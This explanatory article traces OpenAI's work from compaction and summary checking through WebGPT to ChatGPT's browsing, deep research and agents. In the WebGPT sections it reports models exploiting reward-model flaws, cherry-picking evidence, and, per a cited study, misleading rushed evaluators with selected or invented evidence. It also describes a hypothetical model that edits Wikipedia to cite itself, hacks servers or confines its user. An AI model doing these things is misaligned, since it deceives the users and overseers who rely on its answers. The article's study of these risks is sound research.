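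OpenAI later trained a model to do something similar by itself. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows, through a process it calls compaction. When a coding session nears the context limit, the model prunes its history, keeps what matters most, and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is finished. Each new record has to preserve what mattered in the last one, so the process resembles a chain of summaries rather than the tree used in the book experiment. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours.

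Developers can use compaction in their own software. The code sample in OpenAI's *Compaction* sets the server to compress the history whenever it passes 200,000 tokens. At that setting, a two-million-token job would go through about ten compactions. The system sometimes keeps the original message, but when it doesn't, an instruction from the first hour is lost if any of the ten compactions drops it.

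People can't read the compressed record, which is encrypted and which OpenAI describes as opaque and not intended for human interpretation. By contrast, people could check the 2021 summaries against the text below them in the tree. A developer who suspects that compaction lost an instruction can search a log of the session, if they kept one, but can't see what the model carried forward.

OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max for compaction, so recursion was part of the model's training and not only a way of running it afterward. But the announcement and the documentation don't mention labelers judging the compressed histories, and neither cites the book experiment. The grade is again "Resemblance only". OpenAI removed the model, which introduced the feature, from its developer service on 23 July 2026. The feature remains, and the documentation's examples use later models.

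Outside OpenAI, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let the model decide how to divide the task in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), which Wu and colleagues had left to a fixed rule. They stored the long text in a Python session instead of the model's prompt. The model writes code in that session to search the text, cut out the pieces it needs, and call a language model on each one. The researchers reported success on inputs up to about 100 times longer than a model's context window. Some of their experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5, but that doesn't make the method part of an OpenAI product, and its similarity to the 2021 work isn't evidence that it grew out of that work.

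### Who can check the summary?

Longer context windows did not reduce the time labelers needed to check a summary. They may have made checking harder, because a summary written in a single call has no chapter summaries to help a person trace a claim.

Researchers who test book summaries face the same problem. *BooookScore*, the 2023 comparison of merging with running updates, used summaries of 100 recent books, but annotators judged only whether each summary was coherent, so they did not need to read the books. This kind of check can catch a contradiction, such as a character who dies and later appears alive, but it will miss a summary that consistently gives one sister's actions to the other.

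For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues had several language models summarize 26 recent books by merging summaries of chunks. They then hired people who had already read the books to check 3,158 claims in the final summaries. These readers judged over 90% of the claims by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus faithful to the book, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Most of the false claims concerned events or the state of a character, and readers usually needed indirect reasoning about the story to refute them. The summaries also gave too much weight to the ends of books, whereas the 2021 model had favored the beginnings.

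Every summary in *FABLES* came from merging, so the study doesn't show whether a model that read the whole book at once would have made fewer mistakes. Ou and Lapata later found that summaries became more faithful when the merging steps included passages from the source, which suggests that merging causes at least some of the mistakes.

*FABLES* also tested language models as checkers. None agreed closely with the human readers, and agreement was weakest on which claims were false. The human checking cost about $5,200 for 26 books, or $200 a book. At that rate, checking 10,000 books would cost $2 million.

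To limit this cost, the book experiment let labelers judge a large answer with the help of a model's answers to its parts. This method could have remained in use after the summarizer, but OpenAI has not announced whether its labelers ever used it on a deployed model or whether the company gave it up. OpenAI kept looking for ways to have models help human evaluators. In December 2021 it published WebGPT, which quoted sources to help labelers judge facts, and the critique experiment followed in 2022. Critiques apply to a finished answer, so nobody has to divide the task first. The book results offered a practical reason to try something else, because labels from the upper levels of the tree had brought no measurable gain, but OpenAI has not said that this was why its researchers turned to critiques.

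## How did WebGPT make its answers checkable, and how good were they?

Labelers in the book experiment struggled with the length of the source text, but a labeler judging an answer to an open question has no source text. If a model explains why some words count as swear words, the labeler would have to research the history of swearing to check the explanation, and two labelers who did so might reach different conclusions. For *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) interviewed people who had compared such answers. These people often didn't know the topics and had trouble telling whether an answer was correct, even though they could consult Wikipedia.

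OpenAI built WebGPT to make answers easier to check. The model, a version of GPT-3, had to collect quotations while it browsed the web, and labelers judged whether the quotations supported its answer.

### One question in the text browser

Nakano and colleagues used Microsoft's Bing search engine to find pages and built a simple text-only browser around it. At each step, the model receives a written description of the current page and replies with one command.

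| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Follows a numbered link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where a phrase occurs |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| End | Stops browsing, then starts the answer or skips it if the question is nonsensical or controversial |

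If the model writes anything else, the browser ignores it but still counts it as a step.

The paper shows the browser four steps into answering a question about how to train the neighborhood crows to bring gifts. The log of past actions lists a search, a click on a page about gifts from crows, a quotation and a return to the search results. The saved quotation describes crows and their relatives as the only animals known to give gifts to humans, but it doesn't explain how to train them. The search results also list a guide to making friends with crows, and with 96 steps left, opening it is the obvious next move.

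The model starts every step with a fresh context that contains only the question, the quotations so far, the log, the visible part of the current page and the number of steps left. Once it opens the guide, it no longer has anything it read on the first page except the passage it saved.

Browsing ends when the model gives the End command, runs out of steps, or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotations. If it has saved at least one quotation, it then receives only the question and the quotations, and writes an answer with numbered citations.

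This procedure makes the answers checkable in two ways. The Quote command works only if the passage is on the page, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so the model can't make up a quotation. The model also can't see the pages when it writes its answer, so anything it takes from them has to come through a quotation that the labeler can read. It can still misstate what a quotation says, or add something that GPT-3 learned in its original training.

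The researchers also blocked some ways of cheating. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum, so they removed links to Reddit and to Quora, a similar site. They blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or with the answer used for comparison.

### What the labelers checked

GPT-3 couldn't use the browser's commands without training, so people had to demonstrate them. Labelers answered questions in a graphical version of the browser, which gave them nearly the same information and actions as the model. Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 of these demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model answers. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours of work. OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most of whom had a university degree, and the five most active supplied about half of the data.

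Ninety-two percent of the demonstrations and 98 percent of the comparisons used questions from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

To compare two answers, a labeler read each one with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well they supported each claim. The labeler then rated several qualities separately and gave an overall preference. OpenAI asked labelers to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, even above whether it answered the question. OpenAI used only the overall preference to train the reward model, and the other steps were usually optional.

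Labelers counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. OpenAI did not ask them to research the facts themselves. One of the paper's sample answers, to a question about why certain words are "bad", states that each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families. It cites a Vermont Public Radio passage that makes the same points in almost the same words. A labeler can confirm the match in seconds without knowing any linguistics.

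Nakano and colleagues give two reasons for judging whether a claim is supported instead of whether it is true. First, a claim may be technical, subjective or vague, and deciding whether it is true can take an expert, while most people can compare a claim with a passage. Second, researchers can write down a clear procedure for judging support, so labelers should agree more often, and a reward model can then learn from fewer comparisons.

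In the final data, labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74%. These rates are close to those for summaries of short Reddit posts, which are much quicker to judge, so the references may well have helped. But the researchers did not measure agreement on the same answers without references, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Unlike the book team, the WebGPT team did not divide the work into small tasks. They thought it would be hard to split their task into much simpler ones, but worth trying later.

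### Sixty-four attempts at an answer

The researchers trained models of three sizes by behavior cloning and then tried two ways of improving them with a reward model. After reinforcement learning, labelers preferred the largest model's answers to those of its cloned version 58% of the time. With best-of-64, in which the cloned model generates 64 answers and the one the reward model scores highest is used, the figure was 68%. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their final models.

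The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The web is unpredictable, and a model with one attempt has to choose each search without seeing the results first. With 64 attempts, it can visit many more sites, and the reward model can choose among the finished answers. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers by cloned and best-of-n models, so reinforcement learning may have been more likely to exploit flaws in the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on well-chosen settings, while best-of-n does not. When the researchers combined the methods, reinforcement learning made the model's attempts less varied, which left the reward model less to choose from.

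Reinforcement learning looked better than cloning at first, but much of its advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted how long they trained the cloned model and how much randomness they allowed in its answers.

Best-of-64 improved answers much more than doubling the number of demonstrations did. On the reward model's scale, where one point means a preference of about 73%, the 68% preference for best-of-64 is worth about 0.75 points. Each doubling of the demonstrations added only 0.13. If that trend continued, the researchers would have needed nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations, to match that gain with behavior cloning.

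But each of the 64 attempts could use up to 100 browsing steps, so one question could take 6,400 steps. The researchers found reinforcement learning somewhat useful when they had less computing power to spend on each answer.

The wording of WebGPT's answers explained slightly more of the variation in reward than the browsing did, although browsing took many more steps. During reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore had the model write 15 extra answers from each set of quotations, which made training about twice as efficient.

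### Two tests on forum questions

The researchers tested the best model, the 175-billion-parameter version with best-of-64, on ELI5 questions held out of training. They compared its answers with human answers in two ways, and the differences between the two comparisons matter as much as the scores.

| | Against the demonstrators | Against Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | Written by labelers using the same browser | The highest-voted answers on the forum |
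| Judges | Labelers with the detailed instructions | New contractors with short instructions |
| References | Shown for both answers | Removed from WebGPT's answers |
| Judging accuracy | Check whether the references support the claims | Use a search engine for claims that aren't obvious |
| WebGPT preferred | 56% | 69% |

The 56% result is the fairer test, because both sides had the same tools and similar instructions. On factual accuracy alone, WebGPT and the demonstrators were about even. Nakano and colleagues argue that comparisons were essential to beating the demonstrators, since a model that only imitates people would not normally outperform them. They allow that imitation might do so by smoothing out individual people's mistakes, but the other results suggest that it didn't here. If the best model beats the cloned model 68% of the time and the demonstrators 56%, then on the reward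 model's scale the cloned model would beat the demonstrators only about 37% of the time.

However, the judges in this test used the same criteria that were used to train the reward model. The result shows that WebGPT met those criteria slightly better than the people who had demonstrated the task. The test would not detect any problem those criteria overlook, which could include a source that looks reliable but is wrong.

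The Reddit test is less exposed to that problem because it used new judges and asked them directly about accuracy, but it has other problems. Many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers, and the highest-voted answer to the question about bad words recommends a podcast. People who post there also want an original, simple explanation more than a digest of web pages. WebGPT's style may have given it away even without citations, and the judges were told not to open links in the Reddit answers. Without references, they also faced the difficulty that Krishna and colleagues had described. For these reasons, the researchers considered the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful. Still, WebGPT's 69% was a big improvement on the best model by Krishna and colleagues, which won only 23% of its comparisons with Reddit answers, though it used far less computation.

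*WebGLM* (2023), a paper that introduced a rival system, reports a later, less favorable test. Evaluators ranked answers from several systems and one written by a person for each of 200 questions from OpenAI's published samples. With the citation marks removed, they preferred the largest WebGPT model's answer to the human one 45% of the time. On 200 questions, chance alone could move that figure by several points, so it is hard to distinguish from a tie. Together, the three results put WebGPT at about the level of a careful person who spends 15 minutes on the question.

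### Questions that invite a false answer

WebGPT did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer wrongly because they believe a myth. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. With one prompt, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you.

The test scores truth and informativeness separately, because a model can avoid false statements by refusing to answer. With a more cautious prompt, the largest GPT-3 model replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which counts as true. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, and 75% of its answers were true, while 54% were both true and informative.

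WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures, and its share of true and informative answers rose with model size, unlike GPT-3's. WebGPT still performed well below humans. The comparison with GPT-3 is slightly uneven because people rated WebGPT's answers, while an automatic measure rated GPT-3's. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed unfinished sentences. This accidentally left about 3% of the answers empty, and those counted as true but uninformative.

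Nakano and colleagues gave an example of WebGPT answering falsely because it relied on an unreliable source. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They suspected that training on ELI5 had not prepared the model for questions designed to trick it, and proposed adding such questions to the training.

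Browsing helped more clearly with trivia. The researchers trained GPT-3 to give short answers to trivia questions, with and without the cloned WebGPT model's output to read. Its accuracy was 69.5% with the output and 58.7% without.

### When a supported answer is wrong

Independent checks found that WebGPT mostly kept to its sources. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) had people compare the sentences in 100 of its published answers with the passages it had collected. The passages fully supported 95% of the sentences, partly supported 2% and did not support 3%. When GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, answered from the same passages, they fully supported 85% of its sentences. Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model to write from documents makes it more faithful to those documents.

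In a sample of 20 questions, the passages WebGPT collected contained enough information to answer 17, while the passages human demonstrators collected were enough for 10. The sample is tiny, but a model that gets 64 attempts at searching might well find better material than a person who makes one.

None of this shows that the answers were true. The evaluators in the *WebGLM* study rated support and truth separately. They judged that 99% of the largest WebGPT model's answers contained only information found in the references, and that 97.5% were true. For the 13-billion-parameter version, 97% of answers contained only information from the references, but only 87% were true. This gap is hard to explain fully, since the evaluators also judged nearly all of the references to be true. At the least, it is a reason not to use one measure in place of the other.

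Labelers also had to decide which sources to trust. OpenAI listed some of the questions this raised, such as what makes a source reliable and which claims are too obvious to need one. Its researchers answered these questions themselves and did not expect everyone to agree. They doubted that the model had picked up much of the nuance, since it still made basic errors.

A worse problem is that the model chooses the evidence on which people judge it. Training rewards answers whose sources convince labelers, so the model can earn reward by leaving out sources that disagree. An answer can misrepresent the evidence as a whole even if every quotation is genuine and every claim matches its quotation. The answer about bad words, for example, has five references, but all of its citations lead to passages from the same radio station's page. That page may be a good source, but a labeler who reads only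 the quotations can't tell whether other pages dispute it.

Nakano and colleagues said that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick in this way, and they expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more contested questions. As an early sign, they pointed to WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. For example, if someone asks why the government faked the moon landing, WebGPT may answer as if the landing had been faked.

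The researchers' own small experiment only partly supports this. They wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, in skeptical, neutral and affirming versions. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small to be sure. But the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. The wording of the question had no clear effect on it. In a separate test, they asked the cloned model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture.

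Later research found stronger evidence that training on human approval can encourage cherry-picking. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After RLHF, they approved more of the answers, although the model was barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of its answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The model had learned, among other things, to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

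WebGPT's browser would have prevented invented quotations, but not selective ones. The study by Wen and colleagues shows that ordinary RLHF can train a model to mislead evaluators who have too little time to check, even when nobody intends it. The study used a much smaller model than WebGPT and fixed passages, so it doesn't show how often WebGPT misled its labelers.

Citations can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but readers may be more likely to believe the ones it made. Nakano and colleagues connect this to automation bias, people's well-documented tendency to trust automated systems too much. They worried most about unfamiliar kinds of questions, on which the model could make more mistakes than a person would.

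### Evidence for and against

To counter cherry-picking, the researchers proposed a form of debate in which models are trained to find evidence both for and against a claim. Suppose somebody asks whether carrots help people see in the dark. One model might quote evidence that carrots supply vitamin A, which the eyes need. Another might quote evidence that extra vitamin A doesn't help people who already get enough. The labeler would still need to read only a few quotations, but the first model could no longer win by leaving out the evidence against its claim.

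The researchers described this as a simple case of recursive reward modeling but did not test it with WebGPT. Labelers would have a harder job than before, since they would have to decide which of two well-supported cases was stronger. It would also work only if the opposing model could find the missing evidence.

Jacob Hilton, a leader of the project, wrote about its purpose in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He saw signs with WebGPT that training on human judgments alone was beginning to break down, and he named model-written critiques and debate as possible next steps. He thought that the WebGPT approach, combined with some form of debate and training on adversarial questions, could eventually produce an assistant for which 99.9% of confident claims in ordinary use were not negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that the model should have known was likely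 to be false.

One-sided answers were still common years later. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5's deep-research mode gave only one side in 54.7% of its answers to debate questions.

### Training on the live web

WebGPT had access to the live web during training as well as in use. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that if such a model could also fill in forms, it could edit a Wikipedia article and then quote its own edit as a source. The browser's check on quotations would not catch this, because the text would be on the page. The model could learn to do this without a labeler demonstrating it. If it happened to do so during reinforcement learning and the answer scored well, training would make it more likely to do it again.

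The researchers judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low because its browser could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and GPT-3 was nowhere near capable enough to get around those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that even following a link can have side effects. The researchers wanted developers of more capable models to provide stronger evidence that web access was safe, including during training. They also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access early.

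In an interview published as *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton extended the Wikipedia example, saying that a far more capable model might break into Wikipedia's servers to change articles if developers stopped it from editing them. In a later step, the model locks up its user to keep getting good ratings, which he called a contrived example.

Hilton nevertheless defended the research against the objection that it would encourage others to build models that act in the outside world. He argued in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so only very tight restrictions on access would improve safety, and these would make research much harder. He also thought it better to discover problems while the stakes were low.

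The first argument is weaker for models of moderate ability, which might do serious damage with web access but be unable to escape a closed system. Hilton acknowledged this objection but did not find it persuasive. He did think developers should be careful before training models on tasks that require them to change things in the real world. Answering questions with WebGPT did not require this.

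## How did WebGPT lead to ChatGPT and its web search?

WebGPT answered one question at a time. If someone asked what the weather is like in Cambridge in May, it couldn't ask whether they meant Cambridge, England or Cambridge, Massachusetts. The person couldn't ask a follow-up either, because the model kept no record of earlier answers. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who worked on WebGPT and then led the creation of ChatGPT, traces ChatGPT to an attempt to fix these limitations.

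### A WebGPT that could hold a conversation

OpenAI cofounder John Schulman told Dwarkesh Patel in a May 2024 podcast interview that question answering "really wants to be in a chat". He said that after the first version of WebGPT, it was clear the next one should be conversational. His team spent most of 2022 working on a chat assistant built on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of that year.

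The assistant could browse the web, but the team later played this feature down. GPT-3.5 could already answer so many questions without browsing that it no longer seemed the assistant's most interesting feature. The team was more excited by how well the assistant helped with programming.

Chat also gave labelers a clearer job. OpenAI already offered developers instruction-following models. Schulman described their task as completing a text in a nice or helpful way, which he thought was too vague for both the models and the labelers. With chat, labelers had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave, and the models trained on their work behaved more consistently. The team eventually mixed the chat data with the instruction-following data to get the strengths of both.

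WebGPT tied its answers to quotations to reduce false statements. The chat team found that simpler training could also help. Early versions of the assistant would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things corrected this, even for many abilities the examples didn't mention.

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, but the version OpenAI released in November 2022 had no web browser and cited no sources. It therefore lacked the quotations that had let labelers check WebGPT's answers. Labelers may have seen sources before the release, when the assistant could still browse, but Schulman didn't say whether they did.

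### Do other accounts agree?

Schulman was recalling events from two years earlier, but Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project, had given a similar account much closer to the time. According to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton spent the first half of 2022 developing a chat version of WebGPT. When he left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, he handed the project to Schulman, and it eventually became ChatGPT. The writers had promised to publish nothing without the researcher's approval, so Hilton presumably approved this account.

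techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), based on interviews with four people who worked on ChatGPT, also describes ChatGPT as "effectively born" with WebGPT in December 2021. One of the four, Christina Kim, co-authored the WebGPT paper. The accounts agree well, but Schulman, Hilton and Kim all worked on WebGPT, and people tend to remember their own project as the important one.

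Schulman emphasized different work in 2023, when Kara Manke of UC Berkeley asked him how he got the idea of applying RLHF to ChatGPT. He first described a paper that used human feedback to train models on Atari games and simulated robots, then OpenAI's work on summarization. He didn't mention WebGPT in the published interview, which Berkeley had shortened. But the question was about the training method, which is older than WebGPT, so his answer is compatible with the later one.

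He also told Manke that OpenAI had tried the assistant on 30 or 40 friends and family members, who liked it but weren't very enthusiastic. Few people at the company were excited either, because they already had GPT-4, a much stronger unreleased model.

ChatGPT might have appeared in some form without WebGPT. Schulman told Patel that putting a chat interface on an instruction-following model OpenAI had released a little earlier would have come "decently close". That model was good at writing and poetry but worse at factual accuracy and at knowing its limitations. If he is right, the work that began with WebGPT improved ChatGPT in the ways the WebGPT researchers cared about most.

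There is good evidence that the ChatGPT project succeeded the WebGPT project, but the *AI Safety Concepts Writeup* goes too far in describing ChatGPT as a renamed version of WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT from GPT-3, while ChatGPT came from GPT-3.5, so the model OpenAI released was not the original WebGPT. The team could have reused WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons to train ChatGPT, but neither Schulman nor Hilton said that it did, so the entry under "Method or data reused" for ChatGPT as first released is still "unknown".

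### The browser returns in March 2023

OpenAI publicly connected WebGPT to a product on 23 March 2023, when it announced plugins, tools that ChatGPT could use to get information or act through other services. OpenAI hosted two of the plugins itself, and one of these was a web browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes the browser as motivated by "our own WebGPT" and by several systems from other companies, including DeepMind's GopherCite and Google's LaMDA 2.

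OpenAI demonstrated the browser with a question about the latest Oscars. ChatGPT looked up the results and wrote a poem about them. Without the browser, it would have replied that its training data didn't include enough information. OpenAI planned to offer plugins first to a small number of developers and paying ChatGPT users.

The two browsers had much in common:

| | WebGPT, 2021 | ChatGPT's browsing plugin, 2023 |
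|---|---|---|
| Form of the web pages | Text only | Text only |
| Search engine | Bing | Bing |
| Power to act on websites | Could search and follow links, but not fill in forms | Could request pages, but not submit forms |
| Pages it avoided | Reddit, Quora and pages that overlapped with the question or a comparison answer | Pages that websites had closed to such tools |
| What the reader saw | Numbered citations to passages copied from the pages | Citations and a list of the sites visited |
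| Setting | One question, one answer | A conversation |
| Training that OpenAI described | Demonstrations, comparisons and best-of-64 | None |

The plugin enforced its read-only limit by allowing only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to load a page. The company said this reduced some safety risks without eliminating them. OpenAI left out form submission and other "transactional" operations because they raised more security and safety problems. Nakano and colleagues had relied on a similar restriction when they judged WebGPT's risk to be very low.

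Some of the differences come from putting the browser into a product. WebGPT blocked certain pages to stop the model from cheating in an experiment. The plugin followed robots.txt, a file in which website owners leave instructions for automated visitors, and limited how often it visited sites. OpenAI also hoped the links would send readers to the sites.

Labelers had checked WebGPT's sources, but with ChatGPT's browsing plugin that job fell to users. The plugin's citations were meant to help users verify an answer and to credit the publishers. OpenAI also said that letting models do "thorough and interpretable research" had exciting prospects for scalable alignment, a term that overlaps with scalable oversight, but it didn't explain how the plugin would contribute.

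Three of WebGPT's 18 authors, Hilton, Kim and Schulman, are on the list of plugin contributors. Hilton had left OpenAI before ChatGPT's release, so his credit was probably for earlier work. The list also includes Jacob Menick, a lead author of the GopherCite paper, which makes it harder to separate WebGPT's influence from that of its rivals. But OpenAI named WebGPT as a motivation for the browsing plugin, which shared most of WebGPT's design, so the plugin is graded "Design adopted".

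### Search, deep research and agents

OpenAI turned browsing off on 3 July 2023, after learning that ChatGPT would sometimes display the full text of a web page when asked. The company said it wanted to do right by content owners. It restored the feature for paying users on 27 September. Long quotations make an answer easier for a labeler to check, but publishers may not want a popular product to reproduce their pages. OpenAI could mostly ignore this conflict with WebGPT, which was a research prototype.

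OpenAI opened SearchGPT, a prototype search service, to a small group of testers on 25 July 2024. It added search to ChatGPT on 31 October, starting with subscribers and people on the prototype's waitlist. ChatGPT could then search the web automatically or at the user's request.

OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search model was a version of GPT-4o trained further on synthetic data (text produced by models), including outputs from o1-preview, one of the company's first reasoning models. WebGPT had learned to browse from people's demonstrations, whereas a stronger model supplied at least some of the examples for the later system.

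Deep research, which OpenAI launched on 2 February 2025, did the kind of work WebGPT had attempted, on a much larger scale. A user asked a question, and the model spent 5 to 30 minutes searching and reading before it returned a report with citations. It ran on a version of the reasoning model o3, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to browse.

The change of method is striking because reinforcement learning had added hardly anything to best-of-64 in WebGPT, perhaps partly because it exploited flaws in the reward model. According to OpenAI's safety report for deep research, some tasks had known correct answers, while others were open-ended and came with rubrics listing what a good response should contain. A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric. A known correct answer is much harder to exploit than a prediction of what labelers would prefer, although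 a model that grades long reports by rubric can still make mistakes.

Model graders also avoid an inefficiency that had frustrated Schulman. On the podcast TalkRL in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, he said that a labeler might spend half an hour on one of WebGPT's comparisons, but training would use only a single bit of information from it, which answer was better. Training on the labelers' other ratings too had brought little improvement, and other projects had run into the same problem.

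In OpenAI's account of deep research's training, a model thus did the grading that labelers did for WebGPT. It's unclear from the account whether people wrote the rubrics, or whether the rubrics covered the quality of the sources. Labelers may also have judged answers by their references at some other stage or for other models, but nothing OpenAI disclosed about search or deep research shows that they did.

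In July 2025 OpenAI combined deep research with Operator, which could use websites by clicking and typing, to make ChatGPT agent. The team gave the model several tools, including a text browser and a visual browser, and trained it by reinforcement learning on thousands of virtual machines to discover how best to use them, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, which introduces an interview with three team members. One of them, Isa Fulford, had also contributed to the 2023 plugins.

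ChatGPT agent could take actions that the designers of the two earlier browsers had ruled out, such as filling in a form. It also achieved something OpenAI had first attempted before WebGPT. Schulman told TalkRL that in its early years OpenAI had a project called World of Bits, in which a model tried to carry out tasks on websites by looking at the pixels on the screen. The project was "way too early", and the company abandoned the idea for several years. WebGPT revived it in a simpler form, using text instead of pixels.

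Like WebGPT, deep research chose its own searches, moved between pages and wrote a long answer with citations. But by 2025 many companies had built similar systems, and OpenAI didn't credit WebGPT in its announcements of ChatGPT search and deep research, though it had in the plugin announcement. Both products are connected to WebGPT through the 2023 browser and some of the people who built it, so on their own they rate as "Resemblance only".

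### Was WebGPT safety research?

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Hilton's LessWrong post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* listed WebGPT among the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Hilton was still an OpenAI employee, and the company's chief executive and chief technology officer had reviewed a draft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that WebGPT seemed to be one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had worked on, with no obvious relevance to safety.

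Habryka objected to the direction of WebGPT, though he didn't think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous in itself. He wrote that WebGPT was roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and that its main effect would be to encourage others to train models in the same way. In such training, a model takes many actions with possibly permanent side effects and earns reward when people approve of the result. He expected this to produce models that were more strategic, harder to understand and more likely to deceive. He also thought web access could make AI much more profitable and so speed up its development. In his view, people were working on WebGPT mainly to make models more capable.

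Hilton answered that he had led the project to explore ideas for scalable oversight and truthfulness. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had co-written the debate and amplification proposals, defended the project at greater length. Like Hilton, he thought that keeping models offline would do little for safety and that researchers should find problems while the stakes were low. He added that offline models would be much less useful, which would push developers toward smarter and more dangerous ones to get the same work done.

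Christiano added that he had discussed the risks with the WebGPT team early on and had found the case for concern very weak. He believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if the arguments against it had been better. He conceded that WebGPT might draw more interest to web-browsing AI, and he could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, though that wasn't his view.

Another commenter pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT, so OpenAI may have been following the field. But Facebook's system wrote a search query and received a set of documents, whereas WebGPT could read the results, follow links and search again.

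Habryka partly conceded the argument about motives. He was surprised to learn how much the project had been driven by people he knew cared about safety, and said he would probably revise some of his views. He still found he could predict most people at OpenAI better by assuming they wanted to build impressive things, "sometimes with a thin safety veneer on top".

Schulman's account to TalkRL doesn't fully support either side. He named two aims for WebGPT. One was to find out whether a language model could become a kind of agent that completes tasks in many steps, which is capability research. The other was truthfulness, including whether labelers could give good feedback on subjects they didn't know. The paper's detailed work on what labelers should check strongly suggests that safety was a real aim, but the first aim was equally real.

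Later events strengthen Habryka's case about the project's effects. Christiano had argued that nearly all the acceleration of AI came from training more powerful models and from products that brought in money, hype and investment. Within months, the chat version of WebGPT had become ChatGPT, which did more than any earlier AI product to attract all three. By Christiano's test, WebGPT probably sped up AI development. How much is uncertain, because OpenAI could have put a chat interface on its instruction-following model instead. The first ChatGPT also couldn't browse, so its success is little evidence for or against Habryka's more specific fear of training models on the open internet.

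## Do citations in the products let users check the answers?

WebGPT's labelers saw the quoted passages when they judged an answer. To make the same check, a ChatGPT user usually has to open a link and find the passage on the page. The citations provide oversight only if the pages support the answer and someone reads them.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures for answers with citations. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

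Suppose an answer makes 10 statements and has 12 citations. The cited pages fully support 7 of the statements, so recall is 70%. Nine of the citations support the sentences they are attached to, so precision is 75%. A reader who believes the whole answer accepts three statements that lack full support, and one who clicks a citation at random has a one-in-four chance of reaching a page that doesn't support the sentence.

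A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it attaches 20 links to every sentence, it may reach high recall with poor precision. If it cites a good source for only one sentence in ten, its precision is 100% but its recall is 10%. Liu and colleagues also count a citation as sound when it supports only part of a sentence, as long as the sentence's citations together support all of it. For example, a sentence might claim that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit.

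Neither measure shows whether a statement is true, because the cited page may be wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the reader's purpose, for example because it is out of date.

### Audits from 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. The researchers left out ChatGPT because it did not yet cite sources.

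Their annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed, and the product with the highest ratings, YouChat, had the least precise citations. Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest ratings, partly because it copied from its sources even when they were irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated statements about biological evolution. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because there were only four products and their average ratings all fell between 4.34 and 4.62 out of 5. But it does suggest a risk in training a model on the approval of users who don't check its answers.

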